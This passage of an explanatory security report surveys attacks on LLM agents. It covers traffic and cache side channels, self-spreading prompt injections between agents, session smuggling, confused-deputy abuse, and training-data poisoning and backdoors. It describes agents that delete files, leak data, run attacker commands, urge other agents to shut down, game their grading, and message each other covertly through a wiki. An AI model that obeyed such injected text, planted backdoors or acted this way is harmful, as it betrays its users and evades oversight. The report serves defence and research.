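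Real networks add further difficulties. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which looked for unapproved agents on company computers, points out that an agent's traffic often passes through a content delivery network shared with unrelated services. A network observer also can't see which program opened the connection. An eavesdropper would have to retrain the classifier whenever a provider changed its model or the way it sends answers. A determined state could manage this for a few popular services, but it would be a lot of work for a casual eavesdropper in a café.

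### Padding, batching and dummy packets

A provider can add random text to each piece of an answer (padding), send several tokens together (batching), or mix in dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defences on GPT-4o-mini, one of the models they helped least.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
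| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in lumps |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Even these small drops may matter a good deal when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, an observer of a model with a score of 93.4% reached a precision of only 2.3% at 10,000 to 1, even when trying to catch just a tenth of the target conversations. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, though better attacks could bring it back. Batching worked much better on most of the other models they tried, but it isn't reliable everywhere. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four tokens at a time and were still among the 17 most exposed.

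The researchers started notifying providers in June 2025, and all their measurements predate the fixes. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some other providers declined to act and several never replied.

A fix by a large provider doesn't necessarily protect the applications that other companies build. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of delivering an LLM application and found full defences in only one. Padding requires changes to the streaming format that most smaller developers can't make. In tests on medical and legal applications, the researchers recovered on average about 70% of the information in a conversation. Their attacker could collect examples by using the same application, as a colleague of the victim might. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it was at least 50% similar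 in meaning to the original.

Padding also does little to hide the timing and order of an agent's traffic. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about the amount of data, they could still identify the agents' task from timing and order in 54 to 59% of runs. For research agents, Jeong and colleagues tried adding decoy queries and steering the agent towards general-purpose sites. On average, this made the attack 29% less effective and barely reduced the quality of the agent's work.

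### Caches shared between customers

Other customers of the same provider can exploit a different timing leak without watching anyone's connection. Many requests begin with the same long text, such as a system prompt, so providers keep the results of processing it in a cache. The next request that starts the same way gets its first token sooner. In a test reported in *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026), the wait fell from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. If customers share the cache, one can send a guessed text and learn from a fast response that someone else recently sent it. Confirming a guess this way is much easier than recovering a text the attacker knows nothing about.

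*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, February 2025) reported that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches among all their users. Most providers have since separated the caches, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026). Fahey's tests in November and December 2025 found no sharing between customers who connected directly to OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks.

Customers shared a cache again when they went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter sent all customers' requests from its own account, so each provider saw a single customer. Fahey tested one model per provider. At Groq, every test request from one OpenRouter user hit the cache that another had filled, while at OpenAI only 4.8% did. The leak disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's November 2025 report of the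 problem, but his paper doesn't mention a fix.

Organisations that run models for several clients have to separate the caches themselves. The popular serving program vLLM has a setting that does this by mixing a secret value for each client into the cache's index. Separation slows responses because clients can no longer reuse each other's results. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that it lengthened the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on a medium-sized model under moderate load. They propose keeping the shared cache and delaying answers only when someone appears to be probing it, but this is still a research system.

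### Who has reason to worry

An eavesdropper can usually only guess the topic, the type of agent or the kind of task. Most people wouldn't find this worth collecting. Somebody who watched the wholesaler's traffic might work out that its agent handles invoices at the end of the month, but any supplier could have told them that. Unlike a false memory, traffic analysis also can't change a payment.

It matters more to people for whom the topic itself is the secret:

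- a journalist whose research agent visits sites connected with an unpublished story
- a lawyer whose queries show which kind of case a client is preparing
- a patient who asks about an illness or a pregnancy
- a dissident in a country that monitors its networks
- a firm whose rivals or government would like to know about a planned takeover

Some of these people are already under observation, so a flag is much more likely to be right than in a search through millions of strangers. A wrong flag can hurt them too if the authorities don't care much about the error rate.

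McDonald and Bar Or describe surveillance as a risk but report no case of anyone using their method on real users. The lack of reported cases is only weakly reassuring, because passively watching traffic leaves no record with the victim.

People in these groups can choose a provider that pads its answers. An operator can also turn off streaming, so that an eavesdropper sees little more than the total length and the delay. For an agent that browses from the user's own machine, hiding the domain names is probably more useful than either measure. A VPN does that, provided the user trusts the VPN company more than the internet provider.

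## Attacks that pass from one agent to another

The wholesaler's office agent relies on a second agent to read scanned invoices. If a supplier's invoice contains an indirect injection, the second agent may repeat the supplier's instructions in its answer, where they seem to come from one of the firm's own agents.

This can make the office agent more likely to follow them because, as Unit 42 notes, developers often design agents to trust the agents they work with. The office agent can also make payments, which the document reader can't, so an attacker who controls what the document reader writes may be able to get the office agent to make a payment.

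Attackers can exploit links between agents by writing text that spreads because each agent that follows it also sends it on. They can also pose as someone the agent obeys, or get a weak agent to pass their request to a stronger one.

### Morris II, Prompt Infection and Agent Smith

Researchers showed in 2024 that hostile text could spread between agents. Morris II, named after the 1988 internet worm, targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve some of them when writing a reply. A hostile email could get the model to copy it into a reply, which carried it to the recipient's assistant. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that this gave the attacker no lasting control, because the attack ended once the assistant stopped retrieving the email. Prompt Infection, also from 2024, applied the idea to teams of agents that pass their work to one another.

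In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an image to spread an attack between agents. They simulated up to a million agents, all running the small open model LLaVA-1.5, that chatted in random pairs. In each chat, one agent picked an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other saved the image to its own album. The researchers slightly altered one image so that agents would tend to pick it and produce a chosen harmful output. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents were infected.

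To save computing time, the researchers started the million-agent run with the image in 1,024 agents' albums, although in the paper's best-known figure they describe the result as coming from a single agent's album. By their formula, starting from one album would have added about 14 rounds, so the conclusion still holds. Their simulations with 256 agents did start from one album.

Written instructions to spread harmful content infected none of the agents in the same simulations. Two years later, text was enough.

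### When an infection grows

*Agent Smith* includes a simple model of the spread. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects a clean agent when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier recovers during a round. Then

c in the next round = (1 − γ)·c + (β/2)·c·(1 − c).

The first term is the carriers that don't recover. The second is the new infections, where c·(1 − c) is the chance that a carrier questions a clean agent. This is divided by two because each round has one chat for every two agents.

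While carriers are rare, 1 − c is almost 1, so each round multiplies their number by about 1 + β/2 − γ. The infection grows if β is more than 2γ and levels off when the share of carriers reaches 1 − 2γ/β. If β is 2γ or less, it dies out.

In a population of 10,000 agents with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, if ten agents carry the image at the start, 13 carry it after one round and 17 after two, and the number eventually settles at 7,500. If γ is 0.5 and β is unchanged, the image dies out even when 1,000 agents carry it at the start. The number falls to 860 after one round and 744 after two, and it keeps falling towards zero.

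A defence can therefore stop an epidemic without blocking every infection, as long as agents recover fast enough. In the simulations, a full album dropped its oldest image, so agents could recover once the harmful image was dropped. In round 16, 78 to 90% of the 256 agents were producing the harmful output when albums had room for ten images, compared with 44 to 56% when they had room for two.

Persistent memory has the opposite effect. When Zhang and colleagues planted hostile text in a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at every start, the text was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials. For an agent like this, γ is close to zero until someone removes the text from the file.

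### Spread among current agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a set-up based on OpenClaw. Two agents exchange messages and then lose their context, keeping only their files, one of which goes into the system prompt at the next start. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated search to find texts that spread well, including some that made agents delete files or run an unknown program.

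Infected agents that had saved the text in their system-prompt file infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. Those that had saved it elsewhere did so in only 17%, usually because they never brought it up. Since 88% of infected agents used the system-prompt file, the average was about 50%. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule of thumb that an infection tends to grow if each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents, where p is the chance of infecting each one. At 50%, each carrier would need to meet more than two others.

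Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in these tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model. According to the abstract, frontier models tend to be less susceptible, with exceptions, and GPT-5.4 is a rather important one. It did resist in a different experiment, in which one of six agents sharing a coding project promoted the dominance of AI over humans. Harmless enthusiasms, such as one for whale conservation, generally spread more easily than harmful ideas.

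*AgentWorm* tested unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated network. A trial succeeded if the target agent wrote the hostile text into its main configuration file, carried out the attacker's command after a restart, and passed the text on in a later conversation. Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, with success rates ranging from 40% on Kimi K2.5 to 84% on MiniMax M2.5.

The attack had up to three attempts per trial, each lasting up to eight turns. The first attempt succeeded in 22% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. But the 63% understates how often the text spread, because a trial counted as a failure if the agent passed the text on without carrying out the command. On Kimi K2.5, agents passed it on in 55% of trials. An owner watching for harmful commands would have missed the agents that only passed the text on.

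| Route to the next agent | Success in all three steps | Average chain, out of 5 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| A recommended skill | 82% | 4.8 |
| A direct message | 55% | 3.0 |

Chains of direct messages were shorter because each agent had to reproduce the text, which became vaguer as it spread, while a web page or a skill stays the same however many agents pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw similar changes in their chains, where some texts kept spreading after losing most of their original content. The chain lengths in the table are probably somewhat high because these experiments used MiniMax M2.5, the most susceptible model, by default.

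Zhang and colleagues also project that about 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents would end up infected if owners cleaned 5% of the infected agents in each cycle, even with the most resistant of their five models. This shouldn't be read as a forecast, because it assumes that every agent deals with five others per cycle and that each contact spreads the infection as often as in the laboratory. The researchers expect lower rates in busy real channels.

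*Mind Viruses* supports that caution with a test on a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the text had to spread through posts. The same search found no text that spread well there. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the effect of the hostile one. Only a version that partly relied on conventional malware had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash.

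### Warnings and sandboxes

The two studies differ on how much a warning helps. In *Mind Viruses*, a paragraph in the system prompt about ideas that try to spread themselves made agents almost completely immune, even when the search for attacks was aimed at getting around it. Some warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to clean its own file. In *AgentWorm*, the strictest written rules only reduced the attack's success rate on four models from 65% to 37%.

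One possible reason is that the *AgentWorm* rules covered untrusted content and configuration changes but didn't describe text that spreads itself. The models were also mostly different, and *AgentWorm* included malicious skills, which agents have more reason to trust. Neither study tested the other's wording, so an operator can't assume that a warning will give near-total protection.

Blocking dangerous commands wasn't enough either. It prevented the attacker's command from running, but agents still passed the text on in 70% of trials. OpenClaw's sandbox, an isolated environment that discards file changes when the session ends, did stop the attack. The hostile text never reached the real configuration file, and the success rate was zero. The sandbox presumably also discards changes the owner would like to keep.

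Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on. Most were templates or backups, and people who publish their configuration may not be typical, so the true share of agents running without a sandbox is unknown.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (February 2026) described a ClawHub skill designed to propagate. The skill, called wake-up, presents itself as a collective consciousness for AI agents. It instructs the agent to recruit other agents, records who recruited whom, and has the agent check in with a server every four hours. VirusTotal thought it looked like an art project or a social experiment, but warned that the same mechanism could deliver something harmful.

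The skill was real and publicly available, but VirusTotal doesn't report how many agents it recruited, so this is evidence of an attempt, not an outbreak. The same is true of a second skill, whose author called it a "benign memetic virus". It adds reminders to the agent's configuration files, and the reminders can remain after the owner deletes the skill.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at real activity on Moltbook. They found several attempts to start something that would spread, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

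In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing system had found prompt injections that copied themselves through agents' emails and files. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that the copying happened only in simulations. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no confirmed outbreaks among real agents.

In news stories, "AI worm" often means malware that uses AI to break into computers. Such a worm could infect a computer that has no agent on it. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a research prototype of this kind, and *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026) covers a warning about a future risk.

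### False identity

If an agent accepts a false identity, an attacker can exploit it without text that spreads. *Agents of Chaos* tested this in a live laboratory, where twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts and used the chat service Discord.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation. This time it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files on request, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

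Giving the agent its owner's permanent account number would partly solve the problem on Discord. This would help less if the agent also took orders by email and text message, because it would need a reliable way to identify the owner on each service.

Agents can also misrepresent themselves. In Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for connecting agents, each agent publishes a card describing what it can do. A host agent reads the cards and chooses a helper for the task. The security company LevelBlue points out that an agent can be chosen by exaggerating its abilities on its card.

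In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated two attacks by a malicious helper agent. In the first, a financial assistant asked the malicious agent, a research assistant, for market news. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of follow-up questions that extracted the user's earlier conversation and a description of the financial assistant's tools. In the second, it got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't ordered. In an ordinary product, the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

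Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling. It had not seen the attack in real use, and A2A had no flaw to patch, because the protocol carried the messages as intended. It recommends digitally signed cards, which prove who runs an agent but can't show that the agent is honest. Its other main recommendation is to have a person confirm any sensitive action through a separate channel that the model can't influence. In the second demonstration, this would have given the user a chance to stop the purchase.

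### Borrowed authority

Even when every agent is genuine, an attacker can use an agent with few permissions to exploit the powers of one with more. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni demonstrated an example in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI agents. Many companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets.

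The researcher, Aaron Costello, created an account that could submit tickets but couldn't read other users' tickets. He submitted a ticket containing an indirect prompt injection. When an administrator asked a simple agent to categorise the ticket, that agent called a more powerful one, which read a confidential ticket and copied its contents into Costello's ticket. In other tests, he gave a user administrator rights and sent data out by email.

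Two settings together made this possible: Now Assist agents on the same channel could find and call one another by default, and they acted with the permissions of whoever had started the conversation, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation instead of changing the product. AppOmni sells a monitoring tool for such agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its main advice costs nothing to follow. Administrators can require approval for powerful tools and put agents in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call one that changes records.

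This demonstration is easy to confuse with BodySnatcher, a separate ServiceNow flaw that SC Media also credits to AppOmni. BodySnatcher let someone without an account impersonate a user. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on 30 October 2025 ServiceNow patched the flaw on most of the systems it hosts. SC Media reported that nobody had been seen exploiting it.

### Deployments with only one agent

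Many firms run one agent, or a few under the same administrator. Unit 42 considers session smuggling less of a risk when one administrator controls every agent, but having a single owner didn't prevent the attack in the ServiceNow demonstration, because the hostile text came from a user who was allowed to submit tickets.

Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages, through a shared inbox, document or code repository. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent to co-write a set of rules and keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later edited the document to add new rules. When reminded of these rules, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the Discord server. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

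极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a programmers' wiki to leave each other messages. This is a similar connection, but on the public internet and apparently without an outside attacker.

A shared document can help an attack spread because one change can reach many agents. Suppose a hostile text infects one in ten of the agents that read it. If the wholesaler's agent is infected and writes to three suppliers' agents, it infects 0.3 of them on average. If each newly infected agent also reaches three new agents, the chain averages about 1.4 infected agents, including the first. At a software company where 20 coding agents read the same repository, an infected agent that changes a shared file reaches 19 others and infects 1.9 of them on average, so the infection can grow at first.

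The one-in-ten rate is an assumption. In the laboratory, the measured rate was about half for susceptible models and zero for the most resistant one. An agent that reads a shared inbox but can't write anything that other agents read won't spread an infection, although the first infection could still make the agent misdirect a payment.

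## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. It is stored in the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, so every agent that runs on those weights has it. This makes it harder to remove than a false memory or a malicious skill, which an operator can delete without changing the model.

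Training adjusts the weights so that the model's output becomes more like the training examples. Suppose the wholesaler trains a model on records of its agent's work. In a few records, the agent forwards an invoice with an unusual reference code to an outside address. The rest show normal work on invoices without the code. The model can match both kinds of record by learning to forward only the invoices with the code. An attacker can later trigger this behaviour by sending an invoice with the code. The code isn't an instruction, so a filter for injected instructions has nothing to find. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the testers don't know the code.

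### Three ways in

Developers first pretrain a model on huge amounts of public text, mostly from the web, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of contributing to the training data. A developer or deployer may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular kind of work. An attacker could supply some of these examples or tamper with their source. An attacker can also do all the training and publish the finished model for others to download.

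### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would require more poisoned documents for larger models because they train on more text. The team pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger.

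The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested. Those 250 were 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the effect was about the same.

The leading commercial models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for them. Gibberish is a simple behaviour and not very useful to an attacker. In smaller experiments on existing models, Souly and colleagues planted two other behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. But they didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns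 a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also put the documents straight into the training data, so the study doesn't show how hard it would be to get them past a developer's filters.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports a fine-tuning attack whose success seemed to depend on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. That comparison alone doesn't settle the matter, because the result would be the same if adding poisoned examples beyond 2,000 didn't strengthen the attack.

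### Poisoned task runs

Developers often make a small, cheap agent by fine-tuning a model on recordings of a stronger agent at work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such recordings so that the new agent would send a user's confidential information to an outside server when it encountered a trigger.

In a simulated online shop, 100 poisoned runs, or 2.5% of the training data, made the agent leak information in 97.1% of test tasks. With 80 poisoned runs it leaked information in 1% of them, and with 40 it never did. For an agent that browses the web, the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time with 454 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, and never with fewer than about 225. The threshold therefore varies with the task, whether measured in examples or as a share of the data, so it isn't always 250 examples.

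The backdoored agents did their normal tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data. They also did better than the original models, which Boisvert and colleagues note could encourage people to adopt them. The improvement comes from the useful examples in the data, not the backdoor, but a buyer would see only the better score. A backdoor that interrupts the task is easier to notice. When the trigger sent the agent to an attacker's website, the attack worked in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of them.

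An attacker may not need access to the training data. If the wholesaler's agent obeyed an injection in some of last year's invoices, and the firm fine-tunes a smaller model on last year's runs, the smaller model may learn to obey it too. Boisvert and colleagues tested this by placing injections where the stronger agent would read them while it produced the training runs. Poisoned examples made up 5% of the resulting shop data and 2.3% of the web data. When the fine-tuned agents met the same injection, they leaked information in 100% of shop tasks and 91.7% of web tasks, up from 17% and 41% before fine-tuning.

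Screening the recordings helped little. Four safety models caught at most 8% of the examples the researchers poisoned directly, and one also flagged half of the harmless shop data. The best result was on the web recordings that contained injections, where one model caught 69% with no false alarms. That would still leave about 380 poisoned examples, well above the 225 at which the attack started to work.

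Fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples didn't remove the backdoor either. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time in the tool-use test and every time in the web test. However, a quarter or half of the models' original training data had been poisoned, and a weaker backdoor might not last as long.

### From pretraining data to a command on the user's computer

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined the question that the 250-document study left open. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

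The backdoor survived, and on the largest model the attack succeeded for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that might already be on the victim's computer, such as a folder path containing a particular company's name. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The poisoned models' general test scores after pretraining were within one point of a clean model's, and they almost never produced the command without the trigger.

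Hu and colleagues counted a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A 92.7% success rate on that measure could mean a rate as low as 8% per attempt, if all the prompts were equally susceptible. They argue that an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to work. That is reasonable for an agent that encounters the trigger every day, but less so for one that encounters it once.

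The success rate with the ordinary trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% on the smallest model to 51.9% on the next and 92.7% on the largest. Results from three small models are weak evidence about much larger ones, but they show no sign that size protects a model.

The poisoned text came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as the 250 documents contained. But the attack on the largest model still worked occasionally when 0.0005% of the training data was poisoned. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents, so a similar amount of text can plant something more dangerous than gibberish, though perhaps not reliably.

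### Backdoored coding models

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes a backdoored coding model and has no control over who downloads it. They tested two open models in three runtimes, and the attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of cases. Fine-tuning on poisoned runs made the models worse at coding, but a second stage of training, which rewarded them for completing tasks, recovered most or all of the loss without removing the backdoor. Some of the models then scored higher than the clean version.

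Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models. The trigger also appeared in their backdoored models' written reasoning, and the attack almost never worked when it didn't. An operator who monitors the reasoning might therefore notice a trigger that the agent's final answer leaves out.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce BadAgent, an earlier backdoor attack on agents. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights didn't implant the backdoor in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning all the weights of larger models tended to make the malicious behaviour appear even without the trigger, which would make it easier to discover.

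| Study | What the attacker poisoned | Share poisoned | Attack success | Normal performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Recorded runs in a shop | 2.5% | 97.1% | Similar to clean training |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Recorded web browsing | 1% | 99.1% | Similar to clean training |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining text | 0.1% | 10.5% or 92.7%, at least once in 32 attempts | Within one point on general tests |
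| Syros and colleagues | A coding model for download | Several shares | Up to 96.2% | Worse at first, then mostly or fully recovered |

### Adding clean data can make it worse

If a firm doubts some of its fine-tuning data, adding clean examples to dilute the bad ones can backfire, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of another copy of itself, even when that output has no visible connection with the trait.

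A fresh copy of the model, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), never answered in German after training on these lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. On the smaller Gemma-3-4B, the rate rose from 0 to 98.7%.

This is probably because the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned examples. Training can't separate them and tends to link German with the task of writing numbers, so nothing unusual happens in a normal conversation. The clean examples have the same task without the name or any link to German, which leaves the name as the better explanation for the German.

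Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger comes up in conversation. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

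With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 3%.

Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 76%.

If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. These values are close to the measured ones, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match isn't strong evidence for the formula. The formula also can't explain why Gemma learned the behaviour without any clean data once there were about 50,000 poisoned examples.

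The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the way its work was graded, under a system prompt that more or less asked it to. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training data was clean examples of similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. It was 9.7% when the clean data was general instructions and 6.0% when it was maths problems.

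Clean data isn't always harmful. In the German experiment, replacing half of the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the effect, and Clarke and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened a poison. But a firm can't assume that a dataset is safe because a model trained on it alone behaved well. If the wholesaler buys a set of invoice-checking runs and mixes in its own, its own runs are closely matching data that could bring out a backdoor. It should test the model trained on the final mixture, and the test has to include something close to the trigger.

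The experiments used two small language models and mostly light fine-tuning, so nobody knows yet whether the effect occurs in large models or in pretraining. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where an example came from, such as distinctive templates, before mixing data from several sources. They haven't tested this, but in the German experiment the backdoor disappeared when they removed the names.

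### Looking for a backdoor

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner for backdoored models that works without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then searches those pieces for ones that sharply change how it responds.

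The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed sentence, and five of the six whose backdoor produces insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on a model that a customer can reach only through a provider's service. It works best when the trigger is a fixed string and the response is always the same.

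A backdoor that responds to a subject may be much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, for a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter, only one of 512 texts produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the scanner, not the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer this kind of trigger from a known bad behaviour, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

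Another option is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a simple classifier scored above 99% at separating triggered inputs from ordinary ones, where guessing would score 50%. Boisvert and colleagues tested a different monitoring method, which caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless airline customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks, because the data that defined normal behaviour differed from the agent's actual work.

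The signature on a model file, like the one on an agent card, identifies its publisher, but *Agents of Chaos* notes that it doesn't show that the model behaves safely.

### Malicious models in circulation

All the backdoors described so far were demonstrations. Criminals have published malicious models for download, but in the cases from November 2026 the harmful part was in the files that came with the weights.

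*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads in total. As with skills, the download count is not a count of victims, despite the title.

Two of the model files had a Windows remote-control program hidden at the end. The other three had an altered chat template, the small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. When a certain phrase appeared, the template added an instruction for the agent to download and run a script. To a user this would look like a backdoor trained into the model, but the model had not learned the behavior, and replacing the template with a clean one would remove the problem.

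KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. A copy of one model was still available on Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads. The security company JFrog found another group of fake models that month, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). These models contained credential-stealing code, but JFrog saw no sign of real victims.

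Düzgün's scan looked for altered templates and hidden data, so five in 3.27 million isn't an estimate of how many models have a backdoor in their weights. Victims might also not recognise such a backdoor. If the wholesaler's agent forwarded an invoice to a stranger, the firm would probably suspect an injection or a mistake before suspecting the model's training.

### Who can do something about it

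A firm that uses a hosted model can't inspect the model's weights or training data. The firm depends on the provider to filter the data and test the model, and can only ask what the provider does.

A firm that fine-tunes a model is responsible for the examples it adds. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. These customers can't use Microsoft's scanner to look for a backdoor they may have introduced, but they can check where their examples came from and leave out runs in which the agent obeyed an injected instruction.

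A firm that runs downloaded weights has the most access to the model and also the most to check. It can scan the files for malware, compare the chat template with the original developer's, and run a backdoor scanner, though none of these would rule out a backdoor.

As with malicious skills, all three kinds of firm can reduce the damage by limiting what the agent can do. If the wholesaler's agent can send data only to approved addresses, a backdoor can't make it forward invoices to an attacker's server.

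## Images and signs that mislead agents that see

The wholesaler's second agent reads scanned invoices, so a supplier can influence it with an image. Other agents get nearly all their information from images. A computer-using agent receives screenshots and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes, and a robot's planner receives images from a camera. Anyone who can put something in view, such as an advertiser or a person with a printed sign, supplies part of the model's input.

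### From pixels to actions

When the wholesaler's agent has to pay an invoice through the bank's website, the runtime takes a screenshot. In many such agents, a program called a screen parser then finds the buttons and links, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them in text. The runtime shrinks the marked screenshot to a size the model accepts, and the model converts it into vectors (lists of numbers), the form in which it also handles words. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini process image and text vectors together, without first translating the image into words. The model writes an instruction to click a numbered box, and the runtime clicks it and takes the next screenshot.

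A text-only agent receives a web page as tokens, which a filter can search. A screenshot also includes advertisements and the desktop background, and an attacker can change each of its pixels slightly without anyone noticing. This makes two different attacks possible.

In one type of attack, the image contains readable text that the model obeys. This resembles indirect prompt injection, except that a filter for written text doesn't detect the words. According to Invicti, a security company, OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications includes instructions hidden in images, audio or video under prompt injection.

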